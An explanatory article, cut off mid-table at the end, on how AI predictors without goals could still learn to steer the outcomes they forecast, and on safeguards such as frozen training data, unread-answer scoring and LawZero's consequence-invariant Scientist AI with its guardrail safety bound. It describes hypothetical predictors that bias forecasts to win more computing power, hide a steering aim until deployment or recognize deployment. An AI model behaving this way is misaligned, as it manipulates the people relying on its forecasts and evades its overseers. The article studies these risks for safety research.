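# Frozen training data and unread-answer scoring as safeguards for AI predictors that have no goals

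## How a prediction changes the data that later judges it

Frozen training data and unread-answer scoring are two ways to train an AI system to make predictions without also training it to influence the events it predicts. Both apply to a *predictor*, a system that has no goals and learns only to state how likely things are. With frozen training data, developers train the predictor on records that they closed before anyone used it. With unread-answer scoring, they score it only on questions whose answers nobody saw. Both methods address a feedback loop in which people read predictions and act on them, their actions change what happens, and developers then use what happened to train or choose the next predictor.

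### Why build a predictor without goals

A capable system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with most goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace much of the danger to goals that no designer specified. A system can pick these up by imitating human writing or by being rewarded in training for pleasing its evaluators. Bengio and colleagues propose a "disinterested" predictor, one with no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about.

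A predictor that has no goals can still contain a great deal of information about goals. It may forecast that a negotiator will bluff, or that its own published forecast will move a market. But it should not select a forecast because of the effect that forecast will have.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account of the same design from the research organisation LawZero, lists scientific questions the predictor could answer, such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease, and safety questions, such as whether running a piece of code poses a security risk. Answering the safety questions would let the predictor act as a guardrail for AI agents that people do not fully trust. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes deploying a software patch and the predictor estimates the likely consequences. The lack of goals matters most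 in this role, because a guardrail with its own preferences could let harmful actions through by understating their risk.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) offer another argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They think developers have a better chance of instilling a prediction objective than most others, because it is so simple. They mean a *myopic* objective, under which each output is the best available prediction and never a move to make later predictions easier. A system that optimized for long-run accuracy might, in their extreme example, "turn the world into a supercomputer" for making good predictions.

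### The feedback path

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose predictions of loan defaults can affect the data later used for training. The percentage below is only illustrative.

1. The predictor gives an answer: this applicant has a 20% chance of default.
2. A loan officer reads it.
3. The officer acts on it by charging a higher interest rate.
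4. The higher payments make default more likely, and the outcome is a default.
5. The bank records the applicant's details and the default as data.
6. During training, a program compares the predictor's output with that record and computes a *loss*, a number that grows with the size of the error.
7. Developers adjust the predictor to reduce the loss, and the bank deploys the result as its next predictor.

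The *feedback path* is this route from an answer, through readers and the world, to the data that trains or selects the next predictor. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) analyse a similar pipeline as a dynamical system in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They point out that a prediction can change an outcome without creating a loop. If the bank never reuses the default in training or validation, the forecast has still cost the applicant money, but the default has not affected the model.

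Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* when it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter economic activity and so invalidate itself. Some forecasts make themselves wrong, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it up. Others are self-fulfilling, as when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and so gets the click.

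Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon had partly answered Morgenstern's pessimism by 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which do. They and Simon showed that some public prediction will come true as long as the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps. The reason can be seen on a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical, both running from 0 to 1. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast that is still correct after people have read it and reacted is called a *self-consistent prediction*, or fixed point.

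### A company whose profit depends on its forecast

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) invented 26 companies and trained a small neural network to act as the oracle and predict their profits. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions.

Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. When someone publishes a forecast, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 70% of the 6 plus 60% of whatever the forecast said. With *o* for the forecast:

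profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*

| Published forecast | Resulting profit | Profit minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | −0.6 |

A forecast that the company will earn 6 is exactly right if no one publishes it. Publishing a forecast of *o* changes the profit to 4.2 + 0.6*o*, so publishing 6 raises the profit to 7.8. Changing the forecast to 7.8 raises the profit again. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 10.5, the solution to *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*. Publishing it makes the company earn 75% more than it would have earned without a published forecast.

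*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more general form of this arithmetic. The average outcome is α times a stable signal, meaning a component that does not depend on the model, plus β times the prediction. For a video platform, the signal might be a video's quality and the outcome the time people spend watching it. The self-consistent prediction is α/(1 − β) times the signal, which for the company is 0.7/0.4 times 6, or 10.5. The formula is undefined when β equals 1. If the company's profit were 4.2 plus the forecast, every forecast would be 4.2 too low, so none would be self-consistent.

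### Changing an outcome and changing later inputs

In the company example, an answer alters its own outcome, but answers can also alter later questions. Pagan and colleagues describe speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, the developers then collect recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next model may work even worse for non-native speakers. The answers affected whose speech the product received later, without changing what anyone had said.

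Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change their own inputs in this way. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction, but also by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict or narrowing the interests of those who stay.

An answer that makes its own outcome easier to predict improves its own score, while one that makes later questions easier improves only later scores. Scoring each answer alone, as in myopic training, therefore removes the reward for influencing later questions but can leave the reward for influencing the current outcome.

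Krueger and colleagues built a toy problem in which a prediction can change later inputs. In each round, a predictor guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them worsens the score in that round but removes the randomness from the other number in the next round, which allows a better score then. Predictors trained in the ordinary way almost never made this trade, but those trained with a procedure that copied the winners among competing learners often did.

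### Proper scoring rules

Whether influence pays depends on how developers score the answers. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true expectation gives the best expected score. A common example is squared error with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. If *F* is the quantity in question and *o* the answer, the score is

−(*F* − *o*)²

Suppose a profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal chance. Answering 6 misses by 2 either way and scores −4. Answering 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8. More generally, the expected score breaks into two parts:

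E[−(*F* − *o*)²] = −Var(*F*) − (E[*F*] − *o*)²

E[*F*] is the average value of *F*, and Var(*F*), its variance, measures how widely *F* scatters around that average. If the answer has no effect on *F*, it can't change the variance, and the best answer is *o* = E[*F*]. The logarithmic rule scores a probability forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that this score is the usual training loss for large language models with its sign reversed.

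Most of the theory assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a rare explicit statement of this assumption, from a 1956 paper in which McCarthy assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. Once people read the answer *o* and react, the outcome's mean E[*F*] and variance Var(*F*) may both depend on *o*. An answer can then score well by being accurate, or by making the outcome less uncertain.

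### Self-consistency and steering

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these two routes can lead to different forecasts. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 percentage points. The self-consistent forecast is 75%, since publishing it makes the true chance 75%. The forecast with the best expected score is 83.3%. Publishing it makes the true chance only 76.7%, so the forecast is off by almost seven points. But its expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the self-consistent forecast, because the coin has become slightly more predictable.

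Training can end at either number. A procedure that keeps refitting the forecast to the latest data will settle at 75%, where refitting no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*. Neither the developers nor the procedure aimed to influence the coin. A procedure that compares forecasts by the scores they earn after publication will select 83.3%, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performative optimality*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the two mechanisms as learning, which improves the fit to current conditions, and steering, which changes conditions so that errors are smaller.

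Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the coin example is not an isolated case. For any scoring rule under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence, there are situations in which the one self-consistent forecast does not score best. In the company example, the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 does score best, because the profit has no randomness for steering to remove and the forecast already has zero error.

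A self-consistent prediction can still have large effects on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI system forecasting a run on a bank, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each self-consistent. Under their formula, repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produced leads down to 10% from any start between 10% and 60%, and up to 90% from any start between 60% and 90%. Both end points are accurate, but where training begins determines whether depositors face a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run.

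A record of accurate forecasts is weak evidence that a predictor has not influenced the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Why a gradient step on logged data does not reward influence

Most modern predictors learn by *gradient descent*. A program calculates which small change to the model's parameters would reduce the loss, makes that change, and repeats. In logged data, the outcome is a fixed number. If the company published a forecast of 6 and earned 7.8, the loss for a forecast *o* is (7.8 − *o*)². Its slope at *o* = 6 is −3.6, so the step raises the forecast towards 7.8. The calculation does not account for the fact that a different forecast would have produced a different profit.

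Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write the full slope of the loss after deployment as the sum of a fit term and an influence term. The fit term measures how the loss changes as the model changes while the data stay fixed. The influence term measures how the loss changes because deploying a different model changes the data. Ordinary retraining uses only the fit term. For the coin, the fit term is zero at a forecast of 75%, so training stops there. The influence term at that point is −0.1, so a procedure that included it would keep raising the forecast until it reached 83.3%.

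Programmers call leaving a term out in this way a *stop-gradient*. It tells the software to treat some quantity as a constant when it computes slopes. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that for strictly proper scoring rules, the stable points of such training are exactly the self-consistent predictions. They also suggest that a system trained on historical data might learn an excellent model of the world without learning to shape outcomes through its forecasts, because no forecast can change a record that already exists.

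Other training methods restore the influence term. Izzo and colleagues estimate it deliberately because they want the lowest possible loss after deployment. Treutlein and Hudson warn that two standard reinforcement learning techniques also restore it. Policy gradients adjust a system according to the scores its outputs received, and Q-learning estimates a score for every possible output. *Outer selection* can restore the term too. This is any choice developers make among models, checkpoints (saved versions of a model) or settings based on how each performed. Suppose a team publishes forecasts from several versions of the coin predictor and keeps the version with the smallest average error. Given enough tosses, the team will keep the version that predicts 83.3%, even if every version learned by ordinary gradient steps.

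Training that doesn't encourage a system to influence people also doesn't prohibit it from doing so. Krueger and colleagues observe that such a system may still influence people incidentally.

### Where the two safeguards cut the path

A *fixed dataset*, one that developers close before they deploy the predictor, keeps the outcomes of deployed predictions out of the training data. The company still publishes its forecast and still earns 7.8, but that 7.8 never enters the records from which the current predictor learns. In their mathematics, Bengio and colleagues allow only causal models in which the predictor's deployed answers cannot directly or indirectly cause anything in its dataset. They also prevent outcomes from influencing outer selection by requiring developers to choose checkpoints using the fixed data alone. They call the wider principle *consequence-invariant training*, which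 means never rewarding, ranking or selecting a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about.

Unread scoring cuts the path much earlier, between the answer and the reader. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, each question has a small chance of becoming what they call an erasure event, or an *unread episode*. The system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people do read the answer, and the predictor receives a reward of zero whatever happens next. The formula is

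reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule and *I* is 1 in an unread episode and 0 otherwise. They call a system trained on this reward a *counterfactual oracle*. In the only episodes that count, nobody has seen *o*, so *o* cannot shift the average outcome or its variance. McCarthy's assumption holds again, and the scoring rule goes back to favouring the honest answer. For the company that answer is 6.

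A predictor trained on a fixed dataset of profits from before anyone published forecasts would also predict 6. In both cases the company publishes the 6 and earns 7.8, because neither safeguard stops people who see the answer from acting on it and changing the outcome. Removing the remaining error of 1.8 requires accounting for readers' reactions, which Fornasiere and colleagues see as a dilemma. A predictor that ignores those reactions risks systematic error, but one that accounts for them may acquire an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers.

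## Training on a dataset fixed before deployment

The fullest account of training on frozen data comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which calls its design the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design as a safer path than AI agents that plan and act on their own. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues worked out a mathematical safety case for it. They set requirements that the system would have to meet, and LawZero is still building and testing the parts.

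### The target of training

The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Developers train the predictor to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and a body of evidence:

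*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context and *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* records. *P*₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before looking at any record. It covers a very wide range of causal models (programs describing how some events bring about others) and favours shorter programs.

Suppose there are only two models of a coin. In one, it lands heads half the time, and in the other, 70% of the time. The prior gives them equal weight. The dataset contains three tosses, all heads. The fair coin would produce that run with probability 0.125 and the biased coin with probability 0.343, so the biased model now has a probability of about 73%. The chance of heads on the next toss is then about 65%. The prior and the three recorded tosses determine that prediction, and nothing people do after hearing it can change the training target.

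No computer could calculate the posterior, *P*ₙ, for questions about the whole world, so a neural network, *Q*, approximates it. The training loss, *J*, reaches zero only when *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every question. More computing power can bring *Q* closer to *P*ₙ but can't correct *P*ₙ itself, which may be wrong if the records are thin or misleading.

Bengio and colleagues want a program to label every record before training, so that the predictor doesn't pick up goals by imitating human writing. They call this step *contextualization*. The program labels measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a report that someone said something. For example, a page on which the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is accelerating upward is labelled as a true record of what the society wrote, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether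 the claim is true. The predictor also starts from random weights, because an existing language model would already have learned from unlabelled text.

### What developers may not reward

The predictor's released answers cannot have caused any of the *n* records in *D*ₙ, but they can influence record *n* + 1, which developers may include in a larger dataset for a later training run.

Freezing the data is not enough if developers then keep the checkpoint whose published forecasts were most accurate. Bengio and colleagues therefore ban any signal in the loss, update rule or choice of checkpoint that favours or penalizes a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers.

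In an early version of their introduction, Bengio and colleagues said that the only aim of training was to remove inconsistencies. By the version of 14 July 2026, they had added the more exact condition that the loss and the updates depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior.

The ban covers predicted consequences as well as real ones. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that even a predictor with no contact with the world during training could model what its answers would do after deployment. If training rewarded it for answers expected to reduce its later errors, it could learn to bias those answers so that engineers would give it more computing power.

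Developers may still train the predictor to forecast consequences. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the prediction come true. A forecaster can know that this would work without doing it. Training may penalize the predictor for misjudging whether a published forecast would cause a bank run, but not for causing one.

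### Relabelling equally likely futures

The ban limits what the training code may contain. Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical property that would reveal a preference among outcomes, regardless of how that preference arose, and they define one by relabelling the future.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year, and we swap the words "heads" and "tails" in every description of that toss. The prior gave both results the same probability, and no record in the dataset depends on the toss. If training is not biased toward either result, it should proceed the same way after the swap.

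The general definition uses a relabelling σ that matches each possible world with another. It must leave the past unchanged, including everything that could have caused a record in *D*ₙ, and it must preserve all prior probabilities. Write σ*Q* for the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the relabelled question. *Consequence-invariance* then means, for every such σ:

- for a predictor, *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)
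- for a loss, *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*)
- for a training process, a step from σ*Q* to σ*Q*′ is exactly as probable as a step from *Q* to *Q*′

The Bayesian posterior has this property because it is a ratio of two prior probabilities that relabelling does not change. A predictor that answers 50% to every question also has it, so the property does not imply accuracy. Bengio and colleagues require it only of the loss and the training process, because a randomly initialized network makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly violate it.

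They argue that any loss that rewards outcomes must fail the test. Suppose the prior treats teams A and B alike, and two predictors are equally accurate, but publishing the first predictor's answers makes team A more likely to win, while publishing the second's makes team B more likely to win. If the first predictor has a lower loss because team A wins, swapping the teams' names must reverse the predictors' ranking, whereas an invariant loss would leave it unchanged.

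### A forecast that moves a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that moves one step left or right along a line each round. The predictor publishes the chance of a step to the right, and the true chance then equals the published one, except that the true chance can't go below 25% or above 75%. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore self-consistent, and a predictor could choose among them to push the number in either direction while remaining perfectly calibrated.

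The relevant relabelling is a mirror. It swaps left with right, position 2 with position −2, and a forecast of 75% with one of 25%. A consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

where *z* is the current position. At position 0 this forces a forecast of 50%. The table compares a predictor that steers towards 3 with one that steers towards 0.

| Position | Forecast when steering to 3 | What the mirror rule would require | Forecast when steering to 0 |
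|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −2 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A predictor that steers towards 3 from every position must push right at both −2 and 2, which breaks the rule. A predictor that steers towards 0 obeys the rule everywhere, because it pushes right from negative positions and equally hard to the left from positive ones. The definition therefore rules out a single target on either side of 0 but allows one at 0. It also allows a predictor that pushes towards 3 from positive positions and towards −3 from negative ones.

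Other symmetries rule out more steering. Bengio and colleagues turn the line into a circle and choose the starting position at random after deployment. This makes all positions equivalent, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them.

The available symmetries limit this protection. Bengio and colleagues point out that a great many relabellings exist because all future randomness in their model consists of fair coin flips. But they do not analyse how often a relabelling can turn one outcome into another that the predictor's questions can describe, which it must do to be useful. For example, a future in which engineers give the predictor more computing power has no obvious counterpart with the same prior probability.

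Invariant training also does not guarantee an invariant predictor. If the random starting weights favour neither side, training is equally likely to produce a predictor that steers to 3 or one that steers to −3. Both probabilities could be large, so Bengio and colleagues need a separate argument that they are small.

### Separating the past from the future in the loss

One way to keep consequences out of training is to split the loss in two:

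*J*(*Q*) = *J*_past(*Q*_past; *D*ₙ) + *J*_future(*Q*_future; sg(*Q*_past))

*Q*_past contains the predictor's answers about the dataset, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it. *Q*_future contains its answers about what will happen later, including after deployment. The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, so the second part of the loss treats *Q*_past as a constant.

Suppose a firm's recorded sales grew by 5% a year and reached 100 last year, but the network forecasts 110 for this year. Training could remove the disagreement by lowering the forecast to 105 or by raising the estimated growth rate to 10%. The stop-gradient allows only the first change, so the second part of the loss adjusts forecasts to match conclusions about the past without revising those conclusions.

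Training on a dataset fixed before deployment works only if the future runs on mechanisms that already operated in the past. Bengio and colleagues require this, which amounts to assuming that causal laws do not change over time. They think the split between training data and deployment is enough to satisfy their ban on rewarding consequences, but they have not yet analysed whether it also satisfies the formal definition of consequence-invariance.

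### The safety bound

In deployment, ordinary code called a *scaffold* surrounds the predictor and runs a safety check called a *guardrail*. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. A predictor is *dangerous* if, despite this check, using it raises the risk beyond a limit the designers set.

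Training involves chance, from the random starting weights to the order of the data, so it could arrive at many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

Both factors refer to *loss bands*, groups of predictors with nearly the same loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. As an invented example, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either factor directly.

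The dangerous share of each band starts at no more than *R*_shell, and training multiplies it by at most *C*_bad, so after training it is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either. The same inequality would hold for a badly designed system. In the example, if training multiplied the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing. The safety case therefore depends on the claim that both factors are small.

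| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell | Proved, if a finite *C*_bad exists |
| *R*_shell is small | Argued from the rarity of coordinated errors |
| *C*_bad is small | Argued from consequence-invariant training |
| The guardrail would be safe if it used the exact posterior | Assumed |

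Experiments could refute the claim about *R*_shell more easily than confirm it, because finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow loss band would show that the share there is large, while finding none would be only weak evidence that it is small.

Bengio and colleagues also measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a hazard that the records do not reveal would not count. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

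### Earlier models in the records

A dataset fixed before deployment excludes the new predictor's answers, but it can still contain text written by earlier AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to continue an article on the future of AI, and its continuation ended by crediting the article to "an AI writer". They expected this problem to grow as AI systems published more and wrote better. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was probably played by humans, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a machine. Similarly, a model asked to predict outstanding research may predict what another AI would write, including an AI with harmful aims.

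LawZero proposes contextualization to address the risk of imitation. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, but a predictor trained on labelled records would only learn more about who makes such claims. The same kind of label could also mark a paragraph as a chatbot's output.

Fixing the dataset before deployment can't remove an earlier model's effects on events. If a bank's old model led it to charge an applicant a higher rate, and the applicant defaulted, the default still happened and belongs in the dataset. Hubinger and colleagues observe that data shaped by a close predecessor can contain something similar to self-reference. A new predictor could learn from it how people respond to forecasts like its own. That knowledge would improve its predictions, but a system would also need it to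 steer people.

Text about AI can affect a model's behaviour even if outcomes never feed back into training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour notably more common. Adding documents about aligned AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

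These models learned to continue text, so the experiment doesn't test LawZero's design. But it shows that a model can pick up unwanted tendencies from its data without being rewarded for influencing the world. Freezing the dataset would preserve those tendencies, so preventing them would depend on contextualization. Bengio and colleagues say the assumptions behind contextualization need testing. One test would compare the predictor's answers about a claim when it appears as a fact and when it appears as something a person said.

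### Two predictors that fit the same records

Training on frozen data also does not determine how a predictor will treat its own influence. Suppose that all the records for the company that earns 6 when nobody sees a forecast come from before anyone published one. One predictor always estimates what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Another looks for the answer that will be most accurate once people have seen it. Both answer 6 on the old records and have zero error, so more records from the same period would not distinguish them. After deployment, the first publishes 6, while the second publishes 10.5 and thereby raises the company's profit to 10.5.

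According to Hubinger and colleagues, training on a fixed dataset gives a model no reason to account for the influence of its own predictions, because they never affected the data. Training also gives it no reason to ignore that influence, because the data contain no case where its prediction should have changed an outcome but did not. How the model treats its influence therefore depends on how the network generalizes. They worry that a model might search for self-consistent predictions and prefer the ones that make the world most predictable. Such a world could be bad for people, because they are easier to predict when they are dead.

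Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor that never accounts for how its answers affect their own accuracy, which Hudson and others have called *consequence-blindness*. This property is hard to define because an answer can affect its own accuracy through human readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, or through the choice of later questions. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would reliably produce it. They also consider asking only about times before the predictor existed. Its answers could not cause those events, but it would have to rule out that it was itself running in the past, and users would lose most of the forecasts they wanted.

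LawZero's loss measures more than the fit to old records, because it reaches zero only at the posterior. A predictor that slants its answers to influence events must depart from the posterior on some question, which makes the loss positive. Training is also supposed to include questions about the effects of the predictor's own answers. The records contain few direct answers to such questions, so the answers have to come from the causal models. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these answers accurately an open problem.

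A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that passive data can't settle which causal model is right. If two things occur together, either may cause the other, or a third may cause both, and the post argues that we can only tell which by acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. Bengio and colleagues build the time order into their models, and their dataset can include experiments that other people ran. Where several causal models still fit, the posterior averages over them. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to expect uncertain answers, and it does not show why the predictor would start steering events.

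### Are steering predictors rare?

LawZero's main reply to the remaining ambiguity is that a predictor capable of steering people towards a difficult goal must be extremely rare. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by playing at random. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game needs about 100 such moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to many users, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 people. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

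Errors in a neural network are rarely independent. One change to the weights can lower the estimated risk of thousands of similar replies at once. Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. In an appendix they derive a more detailed limit on the dangerous share of a loss band:

dangerous share ≤ exp(*K* + *K*_start + log *N* − *d*Ψ)

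The term *d*Ψ measures how rare the harmful patterns are. It grows with *d*, roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ. *N* counts the harmful patterns, *K*_start measures how strongly the random starting weights are biased towards them, and *K* measures how far signals available to training, such as gradients, happen to point towards them. Bengio and colleagues expect *d*Ψ to be far larger than the rest, but acknowledge that it could shrink sharply if the harmful errors lie in directions where large changes to the network have little effect on its loss.

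Training could produce steering even if steering is rare among randomly initialized networks. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them by lowering the loss. The safety case therefore depends on steering being uncorrelated, or nearly so, with whatever lowers the loss.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, disputes that. It uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that considers many possible actions and uses any that serve its objective. The essay assumes that the training data is fixed and that nobody acts on the predictor's outputs during training. It argues that a predictor becomes general by making thousands of small internal decisions, such as which inputs to examine and when to stop calculating, and that training shapes them all to serve accuracy. When the predictor later becomes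 able to influence people or obtain more computing power, it would naturally use those abilities for accuracy too. In LawZero's terms, *C*_bad would be large because training for general ability would also favour steering.

A commenter answered that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so a steering predictor would have to develop through early versions that steered badly. Some of those would treat training as deployment and give a worse prediction in order to influence the future. Training would then weaken whatever caused the error. The essay's author replied that an early version would not yet be able to steer and would predict like any other, while a later one would be capable enough to hide its aim. The commenter thought this too specific to expect, and said that nobody expects a network to predict correctly in training and crash after deployment, although that could just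 as well happen.

Neither side offers experiments. The commenter gives a good reason to expect training to remove steering that reduces accuracy on the training questions. That reason does not apply to a predictor that behaves perfectly until deployment. A frozen dataset may make deployment easy to recognize, because questions about events after the last record would be unfamiliar. LawZero's plan to train on questions about the future would make the difference between training and deployment less obvious. It could also let training penalize steering, if the causal models supply the right answers.

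### Training after the freeze

Further training can bring back what the frozen dataset kept out, which is feedback from the consequences of the model's answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained only to match a body of text has no goals as a predictive model, but instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily give it some. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward answers that evaluators approve of. This approval is a consequence of the answer, so the system can learn to produce answers for their effect on the evaluator.

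The same would happen to a finished Scientist AI predictor if a company fine-tuned it with rewards for the accuracy of its published forecasts. The original records would remain frozen, but the rewards would depend on what readers did, and forecasts that made events more predictable would earn higher rewards. Bengio and colleagues accept that such training falls outside their safety case and reintroduces the pressure they designed the predictor to avoid.

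Similar limits apply to tools. The code around the predictor may search a database or run a simulation to help with the current question, and the predictor may use the result as context. If developers train a component to choose which tools to use, they should reward it for bringing the predictor's answers closer to the posterior, and never for the effects of its choices on the world.

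## What a fixed dataset costs as the world changes

If a bank closes its predictor's training data at the end of 2024, the predictor can become less accurate in three ways. Some facts will be missing, such as the current interest rate or the closure of a large local employer. Some relationships will change. For example, a new bankruptcy law might make three missed payments less likely to lead to default. New kinds of event will also appear, such as defaults on a type of loan that nobody offered before 2025.

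Scientist AI assumes that causal laws don't change, which addresses some of these losses better than others. Formally, Bengio and colleagues require every future variable *y* to have the same causal mechanism as some past variable *y*′.

This assumption works well when the predictor is only missing facts. If interest rates still affect defaults as they did before, someone only has to tell the predictor the new rate. The formula *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ) conditions on both the context *x* and the dataset *D*ₙ, so an exact posterior could use the new rate from either one.

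Changed relationships are harder to handle. The assumption can still hold, because a new bankruptcy law and its effects come from older mechanisms, such as legislatures passing laws and borrowers responding to incentives. But the predictor has to learn those mechanisms from records of earlier legal changes. If there are few such records, many causal models will fit them, and the predictor should give an uncertain answer.

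The assumption may be true and still give little help with new kinds of event. Nuclear fission obeyed the same physics in 1930 as in 1945, but nobody had discovered it by 1930. A predictor trained on text from before 1930 would have had little basis for forecasting an atomic bomb.

### Accuracy after the cutoff

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training data ends. To measure how models perform as their training data gets older, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built a benchmark called Daily Oracle. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they selected six news articles and had a language model write questions whose answers became known only when the article appeared. One question was which streaming service would carry a certain film by May 2024. They removed questions that were too obvious or gave away their answers, which left 16,783 true-or-false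 and 14,727 multiple-choice questions.

They asked eight models these questions without giving them access to news. Between the start and end of the period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions, where guessing scores 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. The table gives yearly multiple-choice accuracy for four of the models.

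| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
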